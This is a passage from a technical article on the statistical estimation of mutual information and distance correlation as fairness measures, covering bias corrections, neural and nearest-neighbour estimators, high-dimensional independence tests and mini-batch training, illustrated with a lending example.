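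Chance can't explain the results of a simulation that ranked 1,000 random sets of subgroup results under different rules. Agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (1 when two rankings are identical), ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Random results may not resemble those of real models, but the drop in agreement matters because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups.

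In the MIFair experiments, mutual information and the sum of gaps also ranked two trained models differently. At the strongest penalty that Monnier and colleagues compared, the model they trained with a mutual information penalty had the lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054). The model they trained with the smoothed rate-gap penalty of Cho and colleagues had the lower sum of gaps (0.081 against 0.191).

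*Beyond Base Metric* recommends choosing the rule to fit the harm. For a tool such as COMPAS, where the main worry is wrongful imprisonment, Monnier and colleagues suggest counting large gaps in false positive rates. For broad income inequality, they suggest adding up all the gaps. They also regard weighting by group size as a moral choice. It reduces noise from small samples, but an analyst could equally give small groups more weight because they may be more vulnerable. Mutual information always weights groups by size, so analysts who use it are making that choice, perhaps unknowingly.

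### Who is disadvantaged, and why

Neither measure shows which group is worse off. If the lender's approval rates changed from 50% for group A and 30% for group B to 30% for A and 50% for B, mutual information would change from 0.0175 to 0.0179 nats, and distance correlation from 0.18 to 0.19. The signed difference in approval rates (A minus B) would change from +20 to −20 percentage points.

The measures also don't show why approval rates differ between groups. The lender in the example treats equally creditworthy applicants alike, and its approval rates differ only because the groups repay at different rates. Another lender could ignore creditworthiness and approve a random 50% of group A and a random 30% of group B. Each measure would have the same value for both lenders. Conditioning on the true outcome would distinguish the lenders, provided the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

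Neither measure shows whether a dependence is justified. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity is not always the fair solution, since making up for past discrimination may require deliberately favouring a group. A programme that did this would raise both measures, just as discrimination does.

A value of zero also doesn't show that a lender treats people fairly. Gupta and colleagues argue that limiting the mutual information between a representation and the attribute rules out bad-faith ways of equalising approval rates, such as choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other. This is true for a later user who has only a representation that is independent of the group, but not for the model that creates the representation.

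Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the model outputs 1 for exactly those people in group A but outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability for each person in group B. Half of each group gets a 1, so the mutual information and distance correlation between output and group are both zero. If the lender approves everyone with a 1, a creditworthy applicant in group B is half as likely to get a loan as one in group A.

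## Estimating mutual information from limited data and high-dimensional outputs

The examples so far used exact probabilities, but an analyst has to estimate mutual information from a sample of people. This is easy for a yes-or-no decision and two large groups, but gets harder as the output or the attribute takes more values.

A credit score has one dimension, but a representation may be a vector of several hundred numbers. A model that sorts applicants into 50 occupations produces 50 probabilities, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Combining sensitive attributes also quickly increases the number of groups, since ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,024 of them.

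### The plug-in estimate and its upward bias

The plug-in estimate of mutual information replaces each probability in the formula with the share observed in the sample. It is too high on average because observed rates differ between groups by chance, and every difference counts as dependence.

Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor samples 32 people from each of eight groups. The approval rate among 32 people has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so some groups will appear to have much higher approval rates than others. The true mutual information is zero, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.014 nats, nearly as much as the 0.0175 nats in the loan example.

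Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the bias from a long-known result about entropy. With k categories and n people, the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/2n nats. Mutual information equals H(S) + H(Ŷ) − H(S, Ŷ). With r groups and c possible decisions, the last term has rc categories, so the bias is

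−(r − 1)/2n − (c − 1)/2n + (rc − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(c − 1)/2n.

It grows with both numbers of categories:

| Groups | Possible outputs | People | Bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 10 | 256 | 0.123 |
| 8 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.051 |

For equalized odds the bias doubles, because the analyst has to fill one table for each true outcome from the same people.

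Subtracting the bias corrects the estimate on average, but Bâ proves that it doesn't change the estimate's variance in large samples. If output and group are independent, 2n times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. With eight groups and 256 people, one sample in twenty therefore gives more than 0.027 nats for a lender that treats every group alike. In those samples, subtracting the bias of 0.014 still leaves an estimate of more than about 0.014 nats, although the true value is zero.

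The correction also assumes that most cells of the table contain many people. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four corrections on tables derived from neural networks. The standard correction averaged 0.11 bits where data were plentiful and 3.7 bits where they were sparse. In the sparse case it pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Those impossible values make the problem visible, whereas the other three corrections, two of them designed for sparse tables, "fail silently".

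The plug-in estimate is useless for texts because almost every text in the sample is unique, and so appears to identify the group of the person who received it. The estimate is then close to H(S), the highest possible value, even if the texts are independent of S.

### Adding up probabilities instead of decisions

Monnier and colleagues reduce the sampling error in MIFair by summing predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. A person with a predicted approval probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the "approved" cell for their group and 0.3 to the "refused" cell.

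This helps because probabilities usually vary less from person to person than yes-or-no decisions do. If the probabilities are independent of group, with mean m and variance v, the bias is multiplied by v/(m(1 − m)). With a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this factor is 0.16, so the bias for eight groups and 256 people falls from 0.014 to 0.002 nats.

However, the result measures the dependence that would exist if the lender drew each decision at random with the predicted probability. In the earlier example of two groups with equal average scores but different spreads, this method gives zero, although the decisions produced by a cut-off of 0.6 have 0.216 nats of mutual information with group membership. The method is a reasonable approximation during training, which requires a smooth quantity to minimise, but an auditor should count the actual decisions.

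It also does not solve the problem of small groups. Monnier and colleagues warn that each batch of training data must include enough people from every group. Their results on the Adult data were weaker for equal opportunity, which uses only the people with high incomes, about a quarter of the total. The shortfall was clearest for non-white subgroups.

### Bins, kernels and nearest neighbours

The simplest way to handle a continuous score is to divide it into bins and count the examples in each. The estimate then depends on the choice of bins, as Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*. Merging scores can only lose information, so coarse bins can hide dependence. Finer bins lose less information but add columns to the table of counts, which increases the bias.

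No choice of bins works for long vectors, because ten bins for each of ten numbers already make 10 billion cells. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives the general requirement as N ≫ (A/a)ᴷ, where N is the sample size, A is the range of each variable, a is the width of the finest detail in the distribution, and K is the total number of dimensions. According to the paper, traditional methods often fail in practice beyond about ten dimensions.

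Cerrato and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring one neuron at a time. They make each neuron in a layer output a random 0 or 1, so they can calculate its mutual information with S exactly, and then add up the results. This sum can be less than the mutual information between S and the whole layer, although they claim it never is. This happens when S can be inferred only from several neurons together, as in fairness gerrymandering. Suppose two neurons independently output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a person belongs to group B exactly when the outputs differ. The sum is zero, but the mutual information between S and the pair of outputs is 0.693 nats.

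Kernel density estimators replace the bins with a smooth bump around each data point. Nearest-neighbour estimators adjust the scale to the data, using a wide neighbourhood where points are sparse and a narrow one where they are dense. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published the best-known nearest-neighbour estimator in 2004.

With a categorical attribute, a nearest-neighbour estimator can find the distance from each person to, say, the third-closest member of their own group, then count how many people from any group are within that distance. If two equally large groups have the same distribution of outputs, the count will be about six. If the count is only three, everyone within that distance belongs to the person's own group. The estimate is calculated from the average logarithm of these counts, with a correction for small numbers.

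Nearest-neighbour estimation relies on the mix of groups being roughly constant within each neighbourhood. In many dimensions, even a person's closest neighbours are far away, so the neighbourhood covers regions with different mixes and the differences average out. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) found that Kraskov's estimator underestimated mutual information in all of the paper's medium- and high-dimensional tests.

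### Neural estimators and their ceilings

Neural estimators train a network to tell real pairs of output and attribute from shuffled ones. The best known, MINE (2018), uses a bound due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function T of the output and the attribute,

I(Ŷ; S) ≥ E[T(Ŷ, S)] − ln E[exp T(Ŷ, S′)],

where S′ is the attribute of another person drawn at random. The network adjusts T to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best T is the log ratio between the actual probability of a pair and its probability under independence. In the loan example that choice gives exactly 0.0175 nats. A network that finds the right pattern but makes every log ratio half as large as it should be gets 0.0132, and one that finds nothing gets 0.

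A few rare pairs with large values of T can dominate the second average. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a sample of N has at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N. When the sample misses these rare pairs, the estimated average is too low and the mutual information estimate is too high. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

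InfoNCE avoids this instability by setting the network a multiple-choice task. Given one person's output, it must pick out that person's attribute from a batch of K:

I(Ŷ; S) ≥ average of ln [exp T(ŷᵢ, sᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(ŷᵢ, sⱼ))].

The numerator is also one of the K terms in the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch size of K = 128, the limit is 4.85 nats.

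McAllester and Stratos proved that some ceiling of this kind is unavoidable. Their result covers any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, where the bound holds with at least 99% probability for every distribution. With 50 or more samples, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, even if the true value is in the hundreds. This is because a distribution with a vast number of rare outcomes produces nearly the same samples as one with about N² outcomes, whose entropy is much lower. A procedure whose bound must hold for the second distribution can't give a high value for the first.

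These upper limits rarely matter in fairness work, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the attribute, which is at most 0.693 nats for two groups. An InfoNCE estimate could in principle reach that value with a batch of two, and the theorem's limit for 1,000 people is 18.8 nats. Only a large combination of attributes could bring mutual information near a limit. For instance, 1,024 equally large groups have an entropy of 6.93 nats, which is higher than an InfoNCE estimate can reach with a batch of 128.

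In fairness applications, the difficulty is estimating small values of mutual information. The ordinary model that Monnier and colleagues trained on the Adult data had values between 0.0019 and 0.0037 nats, depending on the fairness notion. An error of 0.05 nats is trivial when the true value is 5, but it is more than 13 times the largest of these values.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most recent benchmarks concentrate on strong dependence. *InfoBridge* (2025), for example, presents an estimator based on diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data). It tests the estimator on true mutual information values from 10 to 80 nats, with 100,000 training examples. A sensitive attribute would need more than 22,000 groups for its mutual information with a model's output to reach even 10 nats.

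The most relevant results come from Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They paired real images so that the two images in a pair shared only information about their class, such as which digit they showed, and they controlled how much they shared. True values ran from 0 to 2.3 nats. They used raw images of digits with 784 pixels, and also photographs that another network had first compressed to 16 or 512 numbers. The table gives the errors, in nats, for true values of 0 and 0.5:

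| Estimator | 784 pixels: 0 / 0.5 | 16 numbers: 0 / 0.5 | 512 numbers: 0 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraskov's nearest-neighbour | too slow | 0.00 / 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Diffusion (MINDE-C) | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.14 | unstable |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner". The oldest method, which also needs the least computation, was the most accurate on short vectors, while MINE and InfoNCE performed best on vectors of 512 numbers. The diffusion estimator did well elsewhere in the benchmark when true values were high, but it gave estimates of 0.06 or 0.07 nats where there was no dependence, about four times the value in the loan example.

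Zero error when the true mutual information is zero is weak evidence that an estimator is good, because one that always returns zero would also achieve it. MINE had no error on unrelated digit images but underestimated the 0.5 nats of mutual information between related ones by about half. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value at every level of mutual information tested on the 16-number vectors, so it was apparently returning zero each time.

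Neural estimators that failed on raw photographs were nearly exact once a network had compressed the images, and Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first. Their network kept information about the class of object in a photograph, which was exactly what the pairs shared. In a fairness audit, a network trained for another purpose may discard the details that reveal a person's sex or ethnicity, which would make the estimate too low.

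Abdelaleem and colleagues explain why compression can work so well. They hid ten related variables inside pairs of 500-number vectors that shared 4 bits of information, and neural estimators recovered about 4 bits from only 256 pairs. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden variables, even about 100,000 pairs were not enough. The number of hidden variables mattered much more than the length of the vectors.

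Weaker dependence also takes more data to detect. For normally distributed data with ten hidden dimensions, their formula gives a minimum of about one pair to detect 4 bits, but roughly 1,300 pairs to detect the 0.025 bits in the loan example. They call this minimum optimistic because it leaves out the data needed to learn the compression.

Gritsai and colleagues trained a network to predict mutual information directly from a dataset. They generated 625,000 training datasets from distributions with known values, and tested the network on datasets of 10 to 500 samples with 2 to 32 dimensions. With 300 to 500 samples, its root-mean-square error was about 0.5 nats on families of distributions seen in training and 3 nats on new ones, compared with about 5 and 6.5 nats for Kraskov's estimator. The tests included true values up to 40 nats, which inflate these averages, so the results are a poor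 guide to accuracy near zero. The network also failed consistency checks based on the data-processing inequality, and Gritsai and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unreliable as a training objective.

### Attribute entropy minus log loss

General-purpose estimators allow for both variables being complicated, but in fairness work the attribute is usually simple. When there are two groups, the probability that a person with a given output belongs to one of them captures everything the output reveals about the attribute. An analyst can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict the group from the output and estimate mutual information from its log loss.

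Let q(s | ŷ) be the probability that the classifier gives to group s after seeing output ŷ. Its expected log loss on new people is

E[−ln q(S | Ŷ)] = H(S | Ŷ) + E[D(P(S | Ŷ) ‖ q(S | Ŷ))].

The first term is the lowest possible log loss, as shown earlier. The second is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's, which is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives

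H(S) − log loss = I(Ŷ; S) − E[D(P(S | Ŷ) ‖ q(S | Ŷ))] ≤ I(Ŷ; S).

The estimate is therefore too low on average, by an amount that depends only on the errors in the classifier's probabilities. In the loan example, a classifier that predicts the correct probabilities of group B (20.5% after an approval and 37.5% after a refusal) gives an estimate of 0.0175 nats. One that always predicts 30% gives zero. An overconfident one that predicts 10% and 50% gives −0.021, even though it correctly predicts that group B is more likely after a refusal.

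Steinberg and colleagues use this method to estimate their normalised measure. It works with any output a classifier can take as input, including text, and needs no density estimate for the output. The classifier's probabilities for the groups already add up to 1, so the method avoids the average of exponentials that makes MINE unstable.

The inequality holds only on data the classifier was not trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise the groups of the people in its training data. Its log loss on them then falls to nearly zero, and the estimate rises to nearly H(S) even when the output is independent of the group.

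In two simulations with 1,000 people, Steinberg and colleagues generated scores that were independent of the attribute and got normalised values of −0.003 and −0.015 on held-out data. They describe the negative values as numerical artefacts and note that they disappear with predictions for the training data. A simpler explanation, suggested by the inequality, is that an imperfect classifier should score slightly below zero when the scores and the attribute are independent, and that using training data hides this by biasing the estimate upward.

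For neural estimators, Abdelaleem and colleagues argue against reporting the held-out value because it tends to be too low. They stop training when the held-out value peaks and report the value on the training data at that point. They also repeat the procedure on smaller subsets, extrapolate to an infinite sample, and report a failure if the trend isn't close to a straight line. On noisy images of digits, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3. This is sensible for a scientist who wants the most accurate figure, but an auditor who accuses a lender of unequal treatment may prefer an estimate that errs on the low side. An uncertainty of 0.12 bits is also about five times the mutual information in the loan example.

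Even on fresh data, a single estimate can exceed the true value by chance. For the perfect classifier in the loan example, the standard error is about 0.006 nats with 1,000 new people, so an estimate of 0.0175 nats would be about three standard errors above zero. Detecting a true value of 0.002 nats with the same confidence would take about 9,000 people.

A clearly positive estimate on fresh data is thus good evidence of dependence, but an estimate near zero could mean either that the output is independent of the attribute or that the classifier was too weak to detect the dependence. Steinberg and colleagues admit that these are hard to tell apart. In the example with two neurons, a logistic regression on the two outputs would detect no dependence, while a small decision tree would recover the full 0.693 nats. Two auditors with different classifiers can report different values for the same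 model, and a better classifier may later detect dependence that both missed.

No classifier can rule out dependence between a score and a sensitive attribute without further assumptions. Suppose the score's range is divided into millions of tiny intervals, each containing people from only one group, with the groups assigned to intervals at random. The score then determines the group, but if no two people in the sample fall into the same interval, the data look exactly as they would under independence. An auditor can rule out dependence only by assuming that the mix of groups changes smoothly with the output, or by examining an output with few possible values, such as the final decision.

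Pinsker's inequality uses mutual information to set an upper limit on the rate gap, but the limit is guaranteed only if the true mutual information is no higher than the value the analyst enters. For two equally large groups, a true value of 0.0005 nats guarantees a gap of at most 3.2 percentage points at every cut-off. A classifier-based estimate of 0.0005 does not guarantee this limit, because the true value may be higher. If a developer uses such an estimate as a training penalty, the penalty can fall while the dependence remains.

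## Estimating distance correlation from limited data and high-dimensional outputs

Estimating distance correlation doesn't require choosing a classifier, because the sample formula uses only the distances between people's outputs and between their attributes. The original formula gives positive values even when output and attribute are independent, but a small change corrects this. Distance correlation also responds only weakly to nonlinear dependence when the vectors are long, and that change doesn't fix this.

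### Why the original formula is too high

The sample formula averages the products of matching entries in two centred tables of distances. Everyone is at distance zero from themselves, so the diagonal entries are never positive in either table, and their products push the average up whatever the data. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, show that if output and attribute are independent, the squared distance covariance of n people averages

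((n − 1)/n²) × E|Ŷ − Ŷ′| × E|S − S′|.

For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the squared distance correlation then averages about 1/(n − 1). With 30 applicants, the root-mean-square distance correlation is 0.19. A lender that treats the groups alike would therefore often look as unequal as the lender in the loan example, whose true distance correlation is 0.185.

Longer output vectors make the bias worse. Suppose an output has p independent coordinates, each with variance v. The squared distance between two people's outputs is a sum of p terms and averages 2pv. As p grows, the sum varies less relative to its average, so the distance between any two people's outputs approaches the same number, c = √(2pv).

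For four people, the table of distances then has 0 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Every row mean is 0.75c, so double centring gives −0.75c on the diagonal and 0.25c elsewhere. If the attribute is also a long vector, its table has the same form with a different constant, so one table is a multiple of the other. The distance correlation is therefore 1, although the vectors are independent.

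Székely and Rizzo prove that the sample value tends to 1 in this way for any fixed number of people. They also computed it for independent vectors and 30 people:

| Length of each vector | Original distance correlation | Corrected squared value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

Sensitive attributes usually have few dimensions, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it. With a two-valued attribute and an independent representation of very many dimensions, the distances between outputs become equal, but the distances between attribute values do not. The distance correlation is then (n − 1) to the power −1/4, whatever the group sizes. This gives 0.43 for 30 people and 0.18 for 1,000.

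### The corrected estimate

The corrected formula leaves out the diagonal and changes the divisors. For two different people k and l, let aₖₗ be the distance between their outputs, aₖ and aₗ the sums of their rows, and a the sum of the whole table. The centred entry is

A*ₖₗ = aₖₗ − aₖ/(n − 2) − aₗ/(n − 2) + a/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

and B*ₖₗ is the same for the attribute. The estimate of squared distance covariance is the sum of A*ₖₗB*ₖₗ over all k ≠ l, divided by n(n − 3). It needs at least four people, and its average equals the true value for vectors of any length.

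The four applicants from the earlier calculation, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, show the difference. One can divide them into two pairs in three ways:

| Groups | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6; 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 and 0.4; 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.025 | −0.067 |
| 0.8 and 0.2; 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.025 | −0.067 |
| Average | 0.042 | 0 |

Assigning groups at random makes them independent of the scores, so the average estimate should be zero. The original formula never gives a negative value, so its average is above zero unless every estimate is zero. The corrected estimate can average zero only because it is sometimes negative. A negative value means that the sample shows no sign of dependence.

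The corrected distance correlation, R*, is the corrected covariance divided by the corrected versions of its two normalising terms. It estimates the squared distance correlation, so the value to compare it with in the loan example is 0.034, not 0.185.

### Tests of independence

A permutation test shuffles the attribute among the people many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real one. It works for vectors of any length and with either formula, because the bias affects the real and shuffled values alike. However, every shuffle requires another sum over all pairs of people.

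Székely and Rizzo's t-test avoids the shuffling. With ν = n(n − 3)/2, the test statistic is

T = √(ν − 1) × R* / √(1 − R*²).

If the vectors are independent, T approaches a Student t distribution with ν − 1 degrees of freedom as both vectors grow longer. The proof assumes that the coordinates of each vector are interchangeable and have finite variance. For 30 people, ν − 1 is 404, so T is practically normal and a value above about 1.65 is significant at the 5% level. In 1,000 simulations with 30 people and independent vectors of 30 numbers, the test wrongly rejected independence 4.6% of the time. When one vector was the other plus noise, it rejected independence every time. RDocumentation describes the software version as a test for vectors whose length is close to or greater than the sample size.

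That theorem needs two long vectors, so it doesn't cover a long representation paired with a single attribute. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, prove that if at least one vector is long, √(n(n − 1)/2) × R* is approximately standard normal under independence. With 1,000 people, any R* above 0.0023 is significant. In their simulations with 100 people, the approximation became more accurate as the vectors grew from 10 to 500 numbers. The approximation requires variation spread over many directions, so it may fail for a representation that varies mostly along a few.

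*The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) gives a threshold that doesn't require long vectors. The test compares nR* + 1 with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so R* is significant at the 5% level if nR* exceeds 2.84. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, nR* + 1 is almost exactly the usual chi-square statistic for a two-by-two table. In other cases the threshold tends to be slightly strict. With 1,000 people, the threshold for R* is 0.0028, compared with 0.0023 from the normal approximation.

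### Why long vectors hide nonlinear dependence

The corrected estimate is right on average, but for long vectors the quantity it estimates measures little except linear dependence, as Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*.

Let τ² be the average squared distance between two people's outputs, and let L be the relative amount by which a particular pair departs from it, so that |Ŷ − Ŷ′|² = τ²(1 + L). When a vector has many weakly related coordinates, L is close to zero, and a square root near 1 is almost a straight line:

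|Ŷ − Ŷ′| = τ√(1 + L) ≈ τ(1 + L/2).

The distance is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance. As explained earlier, squaring the distances between single numbers by mistake turns distance correlation into Pearson correlation. Long vectors have nearly the same effect even when the code is correct.

Double centring removes the constant and every term that involves only one of the two people. What remains is −(1/τ) Σ (ŷᵢ − mᵢ)(ŷ′ᵢ − mᵢ), where ŷᵢ is a coordinate of the output and mᵢ is its mean. The same steps apply to an attribute vector with coordinates sⱼ. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over independent pairs of people gives

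dCov²(Ŷ, S) ≈ (1/(τ_Y τ_S)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(ŷᵢ, sⱼ)²,

where τ_Y and τ_S are the values of τ for the output and the attribute.

If every coordinate of the output is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the attribute, the right-hand side is zero, even if their nonlinear dependence is strong. Zhu and colleagues prove that the t-test then detects the dependence no more often than it raises false alarms. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion with a Gaussian kernel has the same weakness.

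Their theorems require the variances of the coordinates to stay within fixed bounds and the coordinates to be related weakly enough for L to vanish. Both vectors must also be very long compared with the sample size. When each coordinate depends only on a few neighbours, the length has to grow faster than the square of the number of people. For 1,000 people, that suggests vectors of well over a million numbers, far longer than most representations. The approximation for the true distance covariance doesn't involve the sample size, though, so nonlinear dependence contributes little to the measure even in a large sample.

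To check whether a representation is affected, an analyst can measure how much the distances vary. With 500 independent normal coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance is only 6% of its mean. If a representation with 500 coordinates varies mostly along three or four directions, its distances vary much more, and distance correlation works roughly as it does for a short vector.

### Two groups and a long representation

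When the attribute has two values, distance covariance is a multiple of the energy distance between the groups. In *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Zhu and Shao (2019) found that energy distance mainly detects differences in the coordinates' means and in their total variance.

The reason is again that distances barely vary. Let V_A and V_B be the total variances of the groups, each summed over all coordinates, and let D be the distance between their mean vectors. The average squared distance is 2V_A within group A, 2V_B within group B, and V_A + V_B + D² between them. Taking square roots gives

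energy distance ≈ 2√(V_A + V_B + D²) − √(2V_A) − √(2V_B),

which is zero when the means and total variances match.

The table applies this to two groups of equal size and a representation with 500 independent coordinates. In group A, every coordinate is standard normal unless stated otherwise.

| Difference between the groups | True distance correlation |
|---|---|
| B's means are 0.1 higher in every coordinate | 0.24 |
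| One coordinate is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B | 0.21 |
| B's variance is 10% higher in every coordinate | 0.08 |
| B's coordinates are all 1 or −1, with equal probability | 0.002 |

In the last row, a single coordinate is enough to identify the group, because a normal variable almost never equals exactly 1 or −1. Mutual information is therefore 0.693 nats, but distance correlation is almost zero. The formula above gives exactly zero for this row, so I calculated the distance correlation from the higher-order terms of the same expansion.

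The second row shows that distance correlation can be small even when the dependence is linear. One of the representation's 500 coordinates is the group itself, but the other 499 dominate the distances. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) also warns that the true distance correlation between a short vector and a very long one is close to zero, which makes its size hard to interpret.

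### Other distances and other tests

Zhu and colleagues propose computing squared distance covariance separately for every pair of coordinates, one from each vector, and summing the results. Each calculation then involves two scalar variables, and the measure detects any dependence between them. When the data are normal and the dependence is linear, the sum loses little power, because the quantity that determines power stays above 79% of its value for the ordinary measure.

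With two groups, one can get the same sum by replacing the straight-line distance between vectors with the sum of absolute differences between their coordinates. In the last row of the table, each coordinate then contributes an energy distance of 0.20, whereas the straight-line energy distance for all 500 coordinates together is about 0.000007.

The sum misses dependence that appears only in combinations of coordinates. In the earlier example of two neurons, a person belongs to group B exactly when the neurons' outputs differ. The coordinate-wise sum is zero, but the ordinary distance correlation is 0.53. Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simulation where a single number depended on the square of the sum of a long vector's coordinates. The ordinary test detected this dependence much more often than the coordinate-wise test.

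*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), by Chakraborty and Zhang, proposes a class of distances that falls between these two extremes. According to Zhu and Shao, these distances can detect differences in the joint distributions of small sets of coordinates, and can be used with a fast t-test.

Random projections save computing time but don't solve the problem. Huang and Huo (2017) project each vector onto random lines and average the distance covariances of the resulting single numbers, but the average over all directions is proportional to the ordinary distance covariance. Projections also help explain why nonlinear dependence disappears. A random projection adds up many small, weakly related terms, so it is close to normal even if the individual coordinates are not.

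Two papers from 2025 use Chatterjee's rank correlation, which measures how smoothly one variable changes when people are sorted by another. *A Powerful Bootstrap Test of Independence in High Dimensions* (2025) tests one variable against a long list of others. Distance covariance tests had more power when the dependence was linear and spread over many variables. The bootstrap test tended to have more power when only a few variables were involved, and it had more power in every setting where the dependence followed a cosine curve.

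*Spectral analysis of large dimensional Chatterjee's rank correlation matrix* (2025) addresses a different problem, testing whether the coordinates of a single vector are independent of one another. Under one highly local pattern of dependence, with 50 people and 50 coordinates, its test had 90% power and no existing test exceeded 13%. The distance covariance test reached 84% with 300 people and 300 coordinates. The pattern was unusual, and distance covariance did well on a linear pattern in the same paper.

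Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no test can detect every kind of dependence between very long vectors measured on a fixed number of people. If they are right, an analyst has to decide which kinds matter most.

### How many people are enough

Gao and colleagues show that the ordinary test can still detect nonlinear dependence if the sample is large enough. They consider two vectors of length p in which each coordinate of one is a symmetric function, such as the square, of the matching coordinate of the other, so every covariance between the two vectors is zero. The squared distance correlation shrinks no faster than 1/p, and the test's power approaches 100% if p grows more slowly than √n, where n is the sample size.

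Their simulations used squares of independent normal coordinates, with p at about twice the square root of the sample size:

| People | Length of each vector | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 28% |
| 40 | 12 | 52% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% |
| 160 | 26 | 96% |

At the same ratio, vectors of 768 numbers would need about 147,000 people. Power was higher when neighbouring coordinates were correlated, reaching 99.9% with 160 people, which is encouraging for representations whose coordinates are strongly related.

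These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues because the two sets cover different cases. Nonlinear dependence is detectable when p is well below √n, but not when p is well above n². With 10,000 people, these limits are 100 and 100 million numbers, and many audits fall between them. Gao and colleagues say that the behaviour across the full range is still largely unknown, and they leave open the power to detect nonlinear dependence when only one of the vectors is long.

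### Computing cost

The computation needed for distance covariance grows with the square of the number of people. Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over an earlier kernel-based penalty, for which it grows with the cube. Longer vectors also make each distance slower to compute.

Huo and Székely's *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* describes a much faster method for cases where both variables are single numbers, such as a score and an age. After sorting people by score, a program can get each person's total distance to everyone else from running sums, without listing the distances. It adds up the products of distances in a similar way while sorting by the second variable. The number of steps is proportional to n log n, where n is the number of people. For 100,000 people, that is about 1.7 million steps instead of 10 billion. The method relies on putting people in order, so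 it doesn't apply directly to vectors.

### Mini-batches

During training, a developer usually computes the penalty on small batches of people. With 10,000 people in batches of 100, one pass through the data needs 1 million table entries instead of 100 million. The extra training time can be small. Huang and Liu report that training on the Adult data took 59 seconds with their distance covariance penalty and 56 without it. On a large set of face photographs, training took about 45 minutes without the penalty, 46 with it, and 55 with the conditional version for equalized odds.

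The bias of the original formula depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the dataset, and averaging over many batches doesn't reduce it. If a lender had the approval rate and group sizes of the loan example but made decisions independently of group, the formula would give an average squared distance covariance of 0.0063 in batches of 32 instead of zero. That is nearly as large as the true value in the loan example, 0.0071. In batches of 128, the bias falls to 0.0016.

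The bias also affects what the model learns. Under independence, the bias is proportional to the average distance between outputs, so a model can lower the penalty by making everyone's scores more alike, even if the scores already have the same distribution in each group. Lee and colleagues note that Huang and Liu use the biased estimate. The corrected estimate avoids this problem because its average over many batches equals the true value.

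Batches also increase the variance, because they leave out every pair of people in different batches. Under independence, the standard deviation of R* is about √2/n, which is 0.00014 for 10,000 people analysed together. Averaging over 100 batches of 100 gives 0.0014, ten times as much. In the loan example, the standard deviation in a single batch of 128 is about 0.03, almost as large as the squared distance correlation of 0.034. Also, if a group makes up 1% of the population, 28% of batches of 128 will contain none of its members.

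Huang and Liu offer a guarantee for batches of n people. For any margin of error ε, the probability that the sample's squared distance covariance is off by more than ε is at most

C/n + n × C_ε × exp(−√(n/log n)).

The theorem covers all bounded outputs and attributes. Huang and Liu say that it indicates roughly what batch size a developer needs, but it can't be used to calculate one because they don't give values for the constants C and C_ε. Even if C_ε were 1, the second term would be 0.75 for a batch of 128, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. The term would fall to 0.06 for a batch of 512 and 0.005 for 1,024.

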